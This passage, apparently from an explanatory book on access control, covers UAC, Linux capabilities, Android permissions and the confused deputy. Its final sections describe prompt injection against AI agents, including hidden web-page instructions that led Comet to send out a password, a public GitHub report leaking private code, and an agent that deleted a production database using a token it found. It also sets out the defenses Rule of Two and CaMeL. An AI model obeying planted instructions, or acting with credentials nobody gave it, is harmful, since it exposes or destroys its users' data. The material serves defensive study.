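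Separate accounts create compatibility problems. According to Microsoft's advice to developers, an elevated program saves documents in the hidden account's folders by default, so a file that Dana saves there will not appear among her own. A font or background color she chose in the ordinary version of a program will not carry over to the elevated one. Vista avoided these small annoyances by sharing the settings, but the separation that causes them also makes the newer design safer.

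The release has been slow. Microsoft first released the feature in an optional update in October 2025, but had disabled it by December 1 because of an application compatibility problem. It turned the feature back on in test versions of Windows in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). A gradual release to ordinary Windows 11 computers began on August 27. The feature covers the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions but is off by default, so computers keep using UAC unless someone turns it on.

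Some users who tried Administrator Protection had the old problem with existing software. In replies to Brink's Windows forum tutorial, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, one person said that programs from AMD and Logitech requested elevation every time he logged in. Another said that an update had turned the feature on without permission. These single reports do not show how common either problem is.

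Microsoft has also become more cautious in describing the feature. In an earlier description, which Brink's tutorial still reproduces, Microsoft said that the feature "introduces a new security boundary" and promised to fix reported security bugs. Google Project Zero found nine ways around the feature while Microsoft was testing it, and Microsoft fixed them all. But in its notes for the August release, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), Microsoft says that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary". The hidden account still separates programs better than UAC did, but Microsoft no longer promises to treat every future way around it as a flaw.

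### Better programs and worse habits

UAC had much of the effect on developers that Microsoft wanted. After a year and a half, far fewer programs caused prompts, and a standard account became practical for everyday work. Johansson used one to write his article and a book on Vista's security, and the writing never caused a prompt. Most existing malware also did not work properly with standard rights, because its authors had assumed that everyone was an administrator, though they could adapt just as other developers did.

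UAC's effect on users was closer to the opposite of what Microsoft intended. In Johansson's sequence, people would end up reading the few prompts they still got, but the approval rate rose slightly as prompts became rarer. That may just mean that fewer of the remaining prompts deserved a refusal. Still, Russinovich wrote in 2009 that the vast majority of users did not read them. People had been dismissing warnings for years before UAC gave them much more practice at it. Johansson mentions manuals that told customers to click "yes" when a security warning appeared.

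The prompts annoyed customers, which led developers to change their programs, but in the meantime customers got used to approving requests. Microsoft could have relied more on changes that required no decision from users. Letting users change the time zone without access to the system clock removed one reason for administrator rights, and redirecting settings that programs saved in the wrong place removed another. But each of these changes took engineering work and covered only one action or type of program, whereas a prompt could cover every program at once.

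Johansson was reluctant to take the decision away from users altogether. He argued that no software can tell what another program intends. A website that asks for a credit card number may plan to ship a product or steal the number, and only the customer can judge which, provided somebody has given her the right information. This is a good reason to ask people about matters they understand, but a weaker one for asking whether a program needs administrator rights, which most of Motiee and colleagues' participants had no basis for deciding.

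Even a perfect version of UAC would not have protected personal data from malware, and that data is what many people care about most. Johansson pointed out that Dana can open her personal data whatever rights she is running with, so any program she runs can too, including a malicious one. Russinovich agreed that malware with standard rights could do most of what attackers wanted, including stealing or deleting all of a user's data and starting again whenever she logged in. Administrator Protection does not change this. It keeps Dana's ordinary programs out of the hidden account's files, but they can all still reach hers.

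## Linux capabilities and Android permissions: dividing power into named parts

A Windows program that passes a User Account Control prompt gets all of an administrator's rights, even if it needs only one of them. Linux and Android both tried to improve on this by naming each power separately, so that a program could have some without the rest. Linux divided up the powers of root, and Android did the same for access to a phone's sensors and its owner's data. Linux developers had trouble keeping the parts small. On Android the harder problem was deciding which parts each app should get, because that was left to phone owners, who for years had little information to help them choose.

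### Root and setuid programs

Ordinary users sometimes need to do something that only root may do. The ping program, for example, checks whether another computer is responding by sending it a network message that ping assembles itself. Unix reserves this power for root because a program that can assemble any message can also forge one. The traditional workaround is setuid, a mark on a program file that makes the kernel run the program as the file's owner, no matter who starts it. If root owns ping and the file has this mark, Sam can start ping from his standard account and the process will have root's powers.

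Linux Journal's *Making Root Unprivileged* points out that ping typically runs as root for every user, although it needs only one of root's powers. When Sam runs ping, he isn't asked for a password. As long as ping's code is correct, he can use root's powers only to ping. But if a bug lets him run his own instructions inside ping, he controls the whole machine.

### A web server with one of root's powers

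Linux 2.2, released in 1999, gave the parts of root's power separate names, which it calls capabilities. The Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, the official manual page on the subject, now lists 41 of them. CAP_SYS_TIME allows a process to set the clock, for instance, and CAP_NET_RAW allows it to assemble network messages as ping does. (Linux capabilities are different from object capabilities, which are references that each name a resource and carry the right to use it.)

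A web server shows how the system works at its best. The server waits for visitors on a numbered port, usually 80 or 443, and Linux reserves the ports below 1024 for privileged programs. The rule dates from shared machines, where it stopped an ordinary user from passing off a program as one of the machine's official services. An administrator can run the server without root like this:

1. She creates an ordinary account for the server, with access to the web pages and little else.
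2. She attaches CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, the right to open a low-numbered port, to the server's program file.
3. When the server starts, the kernel gives the process that one Linux capability, and the server opens port 443.
4. The server can then give the capability up, because the port stays open without it.

An attacker who takes over this server with a malicious request gets access to the files its account can reach, but can't replace parts of the operating system or read other users' private documents. Linux has let administrators attach capabilities to a program file only since version 2.6.24, in 2008. Before that, a program usually had to start as root and then give up the powers it didn't need, so it had all of them while it was starting.

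The kernel keeps several sets of Linux capabilities for each process, including the effective, permitted and bounding sets. The effective set contains the capabilities the kernel currently accepts when it makes a check. The permitted set contains every capability the process may move into its effective set. The bounding set limits which capabilities the process can gain from a program file it starts. In the simplest case, a newly started program's permitted set contains the capabilities that are both attached to its file and in the bounding set. If somebody has removed CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE from the bounding set, attaching it to the web server's file has no effect.

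Separating the effective set from the permitted set limits the harm a bug can do. A backup program might be permitted to read every file on the machine but put that power in its effective set only while copying, so that the rest of its code runs without it. An attacker who controls the process can still put the power back in the effective set. Removing it from the permitted set prevents this, unless the attacker can start another program whose file grants it again.

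Serge Hallyn, who maintained this part of the kernel, described another advantage over setuid in a comment on *CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (Hallyn, 2012). A process normally loses its Linux capabilities when it starts another program. So if an attacker uses a bug in the web server to start a command shell, as attackers often do, the shell gets no extra powers, whereas a shell started from a setuid program can inherit root's.

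Linux capabilities divide power by kind of action and mostly don't limit which resources the action can affect. CAP_KILL, for example, lets a process send signals, including the signal to stop, to every process on the machine. A backup program that needs to read only Dana's documents must be given the power to read everyone's, unless the administrator gives it access to her files some other way.

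### How one part grew

CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers a long list of operations that have little in common. It lets a process attach disks, change the computer's name, set limits on how much users can store, and insert characters into someone else's terminal as if that person had typed them. In *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, Kerrisk (2012) called the capability "the new root".

Kerrisk counted 1,167 places in the Linux 3.2 source code where the kernel checked for a capability. In 451 of them, nearly 39 percent, it checked for CAP_SYS_ADMIN. He then excluded device drivers, in case they were skewing the result, and code for less common processors. On that narrower count, CAP_SYS_ADMIN's share had risen from 16 percent in Linux 2.2 to 30 percent in 3.2. In Kerrisk's 2019 update to *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, its share of all checks was just over 45 percent.

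The Linux capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN came to resemble root without anyone planning it. A kernel developer who adds a feature that ordinary programs shouldn't be able to use can create a new capability for it, but the manual discourages this because administrators have to keep track of the list and the kernel has room for only 64. According to the manual, CAP_SYS_PACCT, which controls a single function, was probably a mistake. So developers look for an existing capability. In 2012 no one coordinated these choices, and the comments meant to explain the options were out of date. A developer who knew that system administrators would use a new feature could easily choose CAP_SYS_ADMIN because of its name.

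Each such choice also broadened the permissions of later programs. A program that needed any operation under CAP_SYS_ADMIN had to receive permission for all of them, and as the list grew, more programs needed at least one.

Developers had some reason to put new features under CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Adding a feature to a narrow capability gives the new power to every program that already has that capability, without the administrator's knowledge. One commenter on Kerrisk's article ran programs in containers, which are isolated groups of processes, and did not want to search each new kernel for powers those programs had gained. The commenter preferred new features to go under CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which everyone already knew to be dangerous.

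Kernel developers have since moved some functions out of CAP_SYS_ADMIN. CAP_SYSLOG took over privileged access to the system log in Linux 2.6.37, and Linux 5.8 and 5.9 added capabilities for monitoring performance, saving and restoring running programs, and loading certain small programs into the kernel. New programs can use these narrower capabilities, but the kernel still accepts CAP_SYS_ADMIN for most of the same functions so that older programs keep working.

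### Permissions that lead to other permissions

Reducing CAP_SYS_ADMIN would not have been enough, because several other Linux capabilities can also lead to full control of the machine:

| Linux capability | What it allows | A way to get the rest of root's power |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYS_MODULE | adding code to the running kernel | add code that removes the checks |
| CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE | reading and changing any file, whatever its permissions | alter a program that root will run |
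| CAP_SETUID | changing the account a process runs under | change to root, then start another program |
| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | attaching disks, among much else | put files of one's own in place of the system's |

A process with only CAP_SETUID can change its user ID to root's. This does not immediately give it any other capabilities, but when a process running as root starts a program, the kernel imitates traditional Unix and gives the program every capability in the bounding set. That set is normally full, so the new program has all of root's powers. Even with a nearly empty bounding set, the process would be running as the owner of most of the system's files and could change them.

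Not every route to root works on every machine. For example, CAP_IPC_OWNER gives access to data that programs exchange through shared memory and similar channels, which leads to root only if some program running as root trusts that data. One reader of Kerrisk's article argued that splitting root into forty parts that each lead back to root does nothing for security. Another used Linux capabilities mainly to prevent accidents and was happy with them. Both can be right, because an attacker who has taken over a backup program will try to load code into the kernel, which a merely faulty one won't do.

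The number of permissions in a system is therefore a poor measure of how well it divides power. If a program can use one of 41 permissions to obtain the other 40, granting it that one effectively makes it a superuser. Judging a grant means working out what its holder could obtain by using it, and then what it could obtain with that. For example, permission to read Dana's mail can give a program access to many of her other online accounts, because those services will send password-reset links to her mailbox.

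### Permission lists at installation

Android, Google's phone system, runs on the Linux kernel but gives each app its own user ID, so each app has its own row in the access matrix. At first, that row contains little except the app's own files. To use the camera, read the contacts or send a text message, the app needs a permission with a name such as CAMERA or READ_CONTACTS. Android 2.2, released in 2010, had 134 such permissions.

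Up to version 5.1, Android granted permissions at installation. The developer listed the permissions the app requested, and Android showed the list to the user, who could accept all of it or cancel the installation. For apps to end up with least privilege, developers had to request only the permissions their apps used, and users had to reject apps that requested too much.

Android developers did fairly well at requesting only the permissions their apps needed. For *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues wrote a program that compared the permissions an app requested with those required by the system functions it used. About a third of 940 apps requested at least one permission they didn't use. The researchers also checked 40 apps by hand and confirmed excess permissions in 17 of the 18 that the program had flagged. Of the apps with excess permissions, 56 percent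 had only one extra and 94 percent had four or fewer.

Developers requested many unnecessary permissions out of confusion. Google's documentation gave the required permissions for 78 functions, while Felt and colleagues found by testing that 1,259 functions required one. For the rest, developers relied on guesses and advice from message boards, some of it wrong. Among apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81 percent had the phone's own camera app take the picture, so only the camera app needed the permission. Developers also had a reason to request too much on purpose. Android would not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions, so a developer could keep later updates automatic by asking for extra permissions at the start.

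Users did much worse. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study that observed another 25 as they installed apps. In both groups, about 17 percent looked at the permissions. Of the 24 laboratory participants whose attention the researchers could assess, ten did not know that the installation page listed permissions, and three others said they had stopped reading the list. About 90 percent of apps showed such a list, so users could easily have tired of it.

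Reading the list did not help much if people misunderstood it. Only eight of the 302 people surveyed (3 percent) correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, though an answer counted only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. Still, some of the misunderstandings were serious. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it allowed charges to their credit card as knew it allowed calls. Even the researchers learned only after writing the camera question that any app could already view and change the phone's photos without a permission.

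The lists did have some effect. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation, and such people might warn others in their reviews, which most participants read. But even a user who understood every permission could refuse one only by giving up the whole app.

### Asking at the time of use

Android 6, released in 2015, let people install an app without accepting its sensitive permissions. The app has to request each permission when it first needs it, as iPhone apps already did. Users can refuse to let a messaging app see their location and still use it to send messages. They can also better understand why an app requests a permission, because they have usually just tapped a button for a feature that needs it.

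The first use of a permission can be a poor guide to later ones, though. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) studied what apps did with permissions they already had. They gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android 4.1 for a week and recorded 27 million uses of protected functions. In 75 percent of those uses, the user had no sign that the app was running, and most of these happened while the screen was off.

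At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots taken when an app had used one of 12 sensitive permissions, explained what the app had done, and asked whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and the group objected to 35 percent of the 423 requests. The most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the data. One participant could not see why an alarm clock needed their location. Participants objected to 29 percent of requests from the app on the screen and 43 percent of those from apps they could not see. They may have been wrong about what some apps needed, but much of what they had technically agreed to clearly surprised them.

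Asking users about each use of a permission would have been impractical. Requests that exposed sensitive data, such as a location or a text message, alone numbered over 5,000 per person per day, or one every 17 seconds.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the newer method improved on the older one. Over an average of 32 days, 131 people answered occasional prompts on their phones about whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. The researchers then compared those answers with what each permission system would have decided. Accepting everything at installation matched people's answers 25 percent of the time. The newer method, which asks once and reuses the answer whenever the same app requests the same type of data, matched 84 percent of the time, so it still got about one request in six wrong.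 A program that learned from each person's earlier answers, took account of whether the app was visible, and asked only when its prediction was uncertain reached 96.8 percent.

Real decisions also suggest that people put some thought into their answers. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded about 36,000 choices that 1,719 people in ten countries and territories made on their own phones. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. Microsoft's figures for User Account Control included no comparable measure. A request to use the camera is also easier to judge than one for administrator rights, because people know what a camera does.

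Cao and colleagues found that people refused 15.4 percent of permission requests when the app gave no explanation and 7.1 percent when it gave one. An honest explanation helps people choose, but a false one may be just as likely to get them to agree, and the researchers cite earlier work that found that many explanations were incorrect.

Google has since limited how long permissions last. Android 10, in 2019, let people allow access to their location only while the app was in use, which deals with much of the unseen activity that surprised Wijesekera's participants. Android 11, a year later, let them allow access to the camera, microphone or location just once, and began removing sensitive permissions from apps that the user had not opened for a few months. Expiry corrects a mistaken grant even if nobody notices it. However, an app that someone relies on but rarely opens may stop working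 properly until they grant the permission again.

### Letting the user's own action grant access

Suppose Dana wants to put a photo on a birthday card. With an ordinary photo permission, she taps "Add photo", the card app requests access to her photos, she agrees, and she picks one. Her answer to the request gives the system almost no new information, since her next tap will show exactly which photo she wants to share. But by agreeing, she has also given the app access to all her other photos.

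Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, proposed making the choice itself the permission. In their design the "Add photo" button belongs to the system, although it appears inside the card app:

1. Dana taps the button, and the system opens a window showing her photos.
2. The card app can't see into this window or operate it.
3. She taps a photo, and the system passes that photo to the app.

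When a user chooses a photo through a photo picker, the app gets that photo but never has access to the rest of her collection. A separate permission prompt would be redundant, because she has already shown what she wants to share by choosing the photo, which the task required anyway. Web browsers have long handled uploads in much the same way, giving a site only the file its visitor selects, and Android has had a photo picker of this kind since 2022.

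The system has to be sure that the tap is genuine. In Roesner and colleagues' prototype, an app could not generate a tap or cover any part of the button. The button also had to stay in one place, fully visible, for a fifth of a second before it worked, so that an app could not slide it under a finger already on its way down. Pressing a fake button granted no access, so it did not endanger the user's data.

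Many apps could work within these limits. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed sensitive access only in direct response to a user's action. Five needed permanent access, for example to intercept incoming text messages, and the other four could have used scheduled access or let the system display the information for them. These figures count only the access apps needed for their own functions, not the access some of them also had for advertising.

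Wijesekera and colleagues found that three-quarters of requests came from apps the user could not see. This and the figure of 91 in 100 can both be true, because Roesner and colleagues counted apps and what they needed, while Wijesekera and colleagues counted every request, necessary or not. A single app that checks the network several times a second can account for a huge number of requests.

The method has weaknesses even when the user does act. Roesner and colleagues acknowledge that a game could use the system's location buttons as tic-tac-toe pieces, so that players would give away their location with every move. *AWare* (2017) objects more generally that users cannot verify which operation their tap has authorized. Once the card app has the photo, the design also does not stop it from sending the photo elsewhere.

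### When the user does not pick the object

The main limit of granting access through a user's choice is that the user has to make one. A nightly backup runs while its owner is asleep, and an app that texts "I'll call you back" after a missed call has to send the message without the owner doing anything. Roesner and colleagues suggested letting people set a schedule or condition for cases like the backup, and keeping permanent permissions for the few apps that need them. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* likewise recommends authorizing background access separately from access that follows a tap. Wijesekera and colleagues were more skeptical of tying permissions to taps, because many legitimate uses happen without one.

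Permission lists can still be useful in such a system, even if users never see them. Roesner and colleagues would have kept the developer's list as an upper limit on the app's permissions, much like the Linux bounding set. A card app that doesn't need text messages could then never get access to them, whatever its users pressed.

An agent often has to choose the files itself. If Dana attaches her budget to a request, the attachment can serve as permission to use that file. But if she only types "correct the March figure in my budget", the agent may have to look through files she has not chosen to find it. The system could ask her to confirm the file it found, which would work well for one file, but in a task with hundreds of tool calls she would soon be back to answering prompts.

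## The confused deputy: how a permitted action can serve the wrong person

A program can misuse a permission it needs when someone who lacks that permission gets the program to use it for them. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, after an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) recounts the incident in *The Confused Deputy*, changing only inessential details. An AI agent that reads messages from strangers can misuse its permissions in the same way.

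### A compiler and a billing file

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. The trouble developed in stages:

1. Tymshare's staff wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record this in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
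2. To make that possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", the right to write to any file in its own directory.
3. The compiler already let customers name a file to receive debugging information, which helps programmers find errors.
4. One customer gave the name of another file in SYSX, called BILL, which held Tymshare's billing information.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system saw that the compiler had the license and agreed, and the debugging information replaced the billing information.

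Customers had permission to run the compiler and to choose where their debugging information went, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so no check failed. The compiler didn't have a bug in the usual sense either. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging information was correct at first and became wrong only when the compiler got its license.

The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the license for the statistics and the customer's own permissions for the debugging information, but it could not specify to the operating system which it was using. The system allowed the request because one of the two sources authorized it.

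Hardy considered having the compiler reject certain file names. It couldn't reject every name outside the customer's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Rejecting everything in SYSX would have blocked customers with legitimate access to that directory. Rejecting BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and staff would have had to update the compiler whenever they added another.

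Tymshare added a way for a program to specify which of its two authorities it was using. But some programs needed more than two, and the system also protected things other than files. The rule for deciding whether a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Least privilege would have solved part of the problem. The compiler needed to write to only one file in SYSX, but its license covered all of them. A license for STAT alone would have saved the billing information. But a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics, as Hardy points out. Narrowing a permission limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the remaining permission can still be misused.

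### Passing the right together with the name

Hardy's remedy was the object capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it. In his design, the staff give the compiler a capability for STAT, and each customer who wants debugging information gives the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler uses the first to write the statistics and the second to write the debugging information. A customer without access to BILL can't give the compiler a capability for that file, so the attack fails without the compiler having to check anything.

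Unix does something similar when a user directs a program's output to a file from the command line. The shell opens the file with the user's permissions and gives the program an open channel to write to. The program doesn't need to know the file's name or have permission to open it. A phone's photo picker works on the same principle.

An access list can't make the distinction Hardy needed. The list on STAT records that the compiler may write there, whoever suggested the file. Anyone can type a file's name, so under access lists one party can supply the name and another the permission to open the file. With object capabilities, whoever names the file must also supply the permission.

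Hardy's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. He had feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage. He also warned that adding capabilities to a traditional system could combine the disadvantages of both.

The remedy relies on the deputy using each capability for its proper purpose. That was safe to assume of the compiler because its programmers had fixed in advance which output went where. An agent's model decides where output goes while it works, and what it reads can influence those decisions.

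### An assistant that reads and sends mail

Suppose Dana has an AI assistant that can read her mail and send mail in her name. A stranger sends her a message containing instructions for the assistant to forward some of her other mail to an outside address. If the assistant follows these instructions, it searches her inbox and sends what it finds. The mail service checks the access token on both requests, and both checks pass because the token is valid and covers reading and sending.

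Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. In one respect the assistant's case is worse than the compiler's, because Tymshare's compiler was supposed to take file names from its customers, while Dana never meant her assistant to take instructions from people who write to her.

Prompt injection works because the host program joins Dana's request to the messages the assistant has opened and passes them to the model as one stream of text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably identify who wrote them.

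Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A vulnerable website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers solved this by sending the command first and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this solution doesn't carry over to language models because English, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data. For example, "please send this to the accountant" could be an order to the assistant or just a sentence in a letter.

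Developers can train a model to ignore such text, or put a filter in front of it. Both help against known attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and others of twelve published defenses of this kind, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues also cite Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with a hundred.

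Newer models do much better on standard tests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with no outside defense on 949 pairs of a task and an attack. The attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent with Claude Fable 5, and never with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the zero does not show immunity, because the test uses a fixed set of attacks, and in larger trials attackers who adapted succeeded against every leading model covered.

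Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against many real products. Willison describes a case involving the official MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Through this one server, an agent could read public problem reports, which anyone can file, read its user's private code, and publish proposed changes. Instructions in a public report could therefore lead the agent to publish private information. Second Thoughts describes a test of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant. The testers hid instructions in a comment on a web page and asked Comet to summarize the page. Comet created a temporary password for the test account and sent it to the supposed attacker.

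Willison lists more than a dozen affected products from 2023 to mid-2025. Their makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had left by. Attackers could still fool the models, but the models no longer had a way to send anything out.

### Permissions that do harm only in combination

Prompt injection raises a serious objection to granting an agent's permissions one at a time. Reviewers usually ask whether the task requires each permission, and an assistant that answers mail needs both to read it and to send it. Neither permission alone would let a stranger steal Dana's mail, since an assistant that can only read can't pass anything on, and one that can only send has nothing private to reveal. A reviewer could consider each permission carefully and approve it for good reasons, yet the two together would make the theft possible.

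Sometimes it is enough to limit an agent to the tools its task requires. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) note that an agent asked only to summarize a message doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. They propose hiding risky tools from the model until the task requires them and a trusted source, such as the user, has authorized their use. But their system rates the risk of each tool separately, and they acknowledge that it misses tools that are dangerous only in combination. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, name limits on combined permissions as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

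Narrow grants weaken the objection. If Dana's assistant can write only to her accountant, a stranger's message can't make it send her mail to the stranger. But an assistant that answers mail has to be able to reply to anyone who writes, including an attacker. Even if it were allowed to reply only to the sender, it could still put Dana's private mail in the reply.

Willison advises against giving an agent what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can be tricked into giving the data away, and he sees no safe way for people who assemble their own tools to combine them. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft. The third is harder to remove than it sounds, because data can also leave when the agent loads an image from a website or the user clicks a link it provides.

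Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers actions such as deleting files or making payments, so the rule addresses sabotage as well as theft. The rule applies to a session because text that the model has read stays in its context until the session ends. An agent that needs all three properties should act only with approval from a person or some other reliable check.

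The rule leaves three designs for a mail assistant. In the first, the assistant can read mail only from trusted senders. In the second, it can read anything and write to anyone but has no access to private data, which makes it nearly useless for mail. In the third, it can read everything but can send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change designs partway through a session. For example, it might search the web first and then get access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate once it has that access.

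Narisetty and colleagues trace this idea to a model Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data loses its right to change trustworthy data. The program's permissions then depend not only on who runs it but also on what it has read, which an ordinary access matrix doesn't record.

Both rules are crude, but they are easy to apply and don't require anyone to recognize an attack. The most useful jobs for an assistant tend to involve all three properties, and Meta concedes that background tasks fit badly because nobody is there to approve anything. Untrusted text may also arrive through a trusted sender who forwards it. The Rule of Two is meant for attackers, and Meta says it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that read nothing untrustworthy could still delete a company's production database, as one did at PocketOS in 2026 with a token it had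 found.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is meant to let an agent have all three properties while restricting how the agent can combine them. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model plans the actions without ever seeing that text.

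Dividing the work between a planning model and a quarantined model leaves a gap on its own. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that Debenedetti and colleagues found this gap in his design. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the details are in her meeting notes. The planning model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in them. If someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The agent then carries out exactly the steps Dana wanted, but sends the document to the attacker.

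CaMeL handles the request in four steps. The planning model first writes a complete program, having seen only Dana's request and descriptions of the tools. In simplified form:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("name of the document", notes)
document = fetch_from_drive(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
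```

An interpreter, an ordinary program with no model in it, then runs these lines one at a time. When a line calls the quarantined model, that model reads the notes and returns a value in the required form, such as an email address.

The interpreter labels every value with its origin and who may read it. A value made from other values takes on their labels. The address is therefore labeled as coming from the notes, even though it looks no different from an address Dana typed.

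Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy for sending mail might require that Dana trust the recipient or that the recipient already have permission to read the attachment. If the call doesn't meet the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks Dana.

An attacker who can edit the notes could add an instruction to send the payroll file as well. The quarantined model might follow it, but the model can only fill in an address or a title, and the program has no step for sending a second file. The attacker could instead change Bob's address. The program would then run as planned, and only the policy check would stop the document from going to the wrong address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the first an attack on control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order, and the second an attack on data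 flow, meaning the values those actions use.

CaMeL's "capabilities" are labels on values, unlike Hardy's, which are references to resources, but they address the problem he identified. The operating system at Tymshare had no way to determine whether the name BILL had come from the compiler's programmers or from a customer. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where the recipient's address came from, and can prevent Dana's authority from being used to send mail to an address that came from the notes.

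### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Narisetty and colleagues report that in these tests, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77 percent of tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. No attack of the kind CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded, though the model had to process about 2.8 times as much text. Seven percentage points is a small loss for that much protection, but researchers who tried CaMeL on other models and tasks in 2026 found larger drawbacks.

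In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran AgentDojo on 15 openly available models, 13 of them small enough for uses such as running on a person's own device. CaMeL remained secure. Of 13,935 attempted attacks, 20 succeeded, and 17 of those successes were on a single model. But small models often could not write a working program, and one failed to produce a program that would run in 68 percent of attempts.

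Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) questioned AgentDojo in *AgentDyn*. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing something new, so a defense that prevents such changes would block few of the tasks. CaMeL completed none of the 60 longer tasks they wrote, which all require the agent to replan and to follow some helpful instructions it finds along the way, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

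| Test, with attacks present | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, o3 model | 84% | 77% | none of the targeted kind |
| AgentDojo, 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 50% | 27% | 0.14% |
| AgentDyn, four models (Li and colleagues) | 6% to 57% | 0% | none |

CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn is limited evidence against it, because Li and colleagues chose only the kind of task it handles worst. None of these studies measured what share of people's actual requests need replanning. The zero does show that the AgentDojo result doesn't generalize to all agents. The absence of successful attacks on AgentDyn is also weak evidence for CaMeL, because an agent that completes no tasks is bound to be secure.

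Foerster and colleagues tried to extend the method to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planning model could not see the screen, so it had to plan in advance for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. The average program grew to 213 lines with about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. On a benchmark of computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of unrestricted leading models, though some small models improved by up to 19 percent.

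CaMeL lowers task completion less when the models are better. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent shares out among specialized ones. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest two. Models are getting better at writing programs for data they haven't seen, so this part of the loss may continue to shrink. That improvement doesn't extend to tasks in which the data determines what to do next, because no planning model can write down steps that depend on something it isn't allowed to read.

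### Ways around a fixed plan

Narisetty and colleagues complain that researchers have tested CaMeL and similar defenses mostly against attacks devised before the defenses existed, the same kind of testing that made earlier filters look so strong. Some later work does examine CaMeL's design for gaps.

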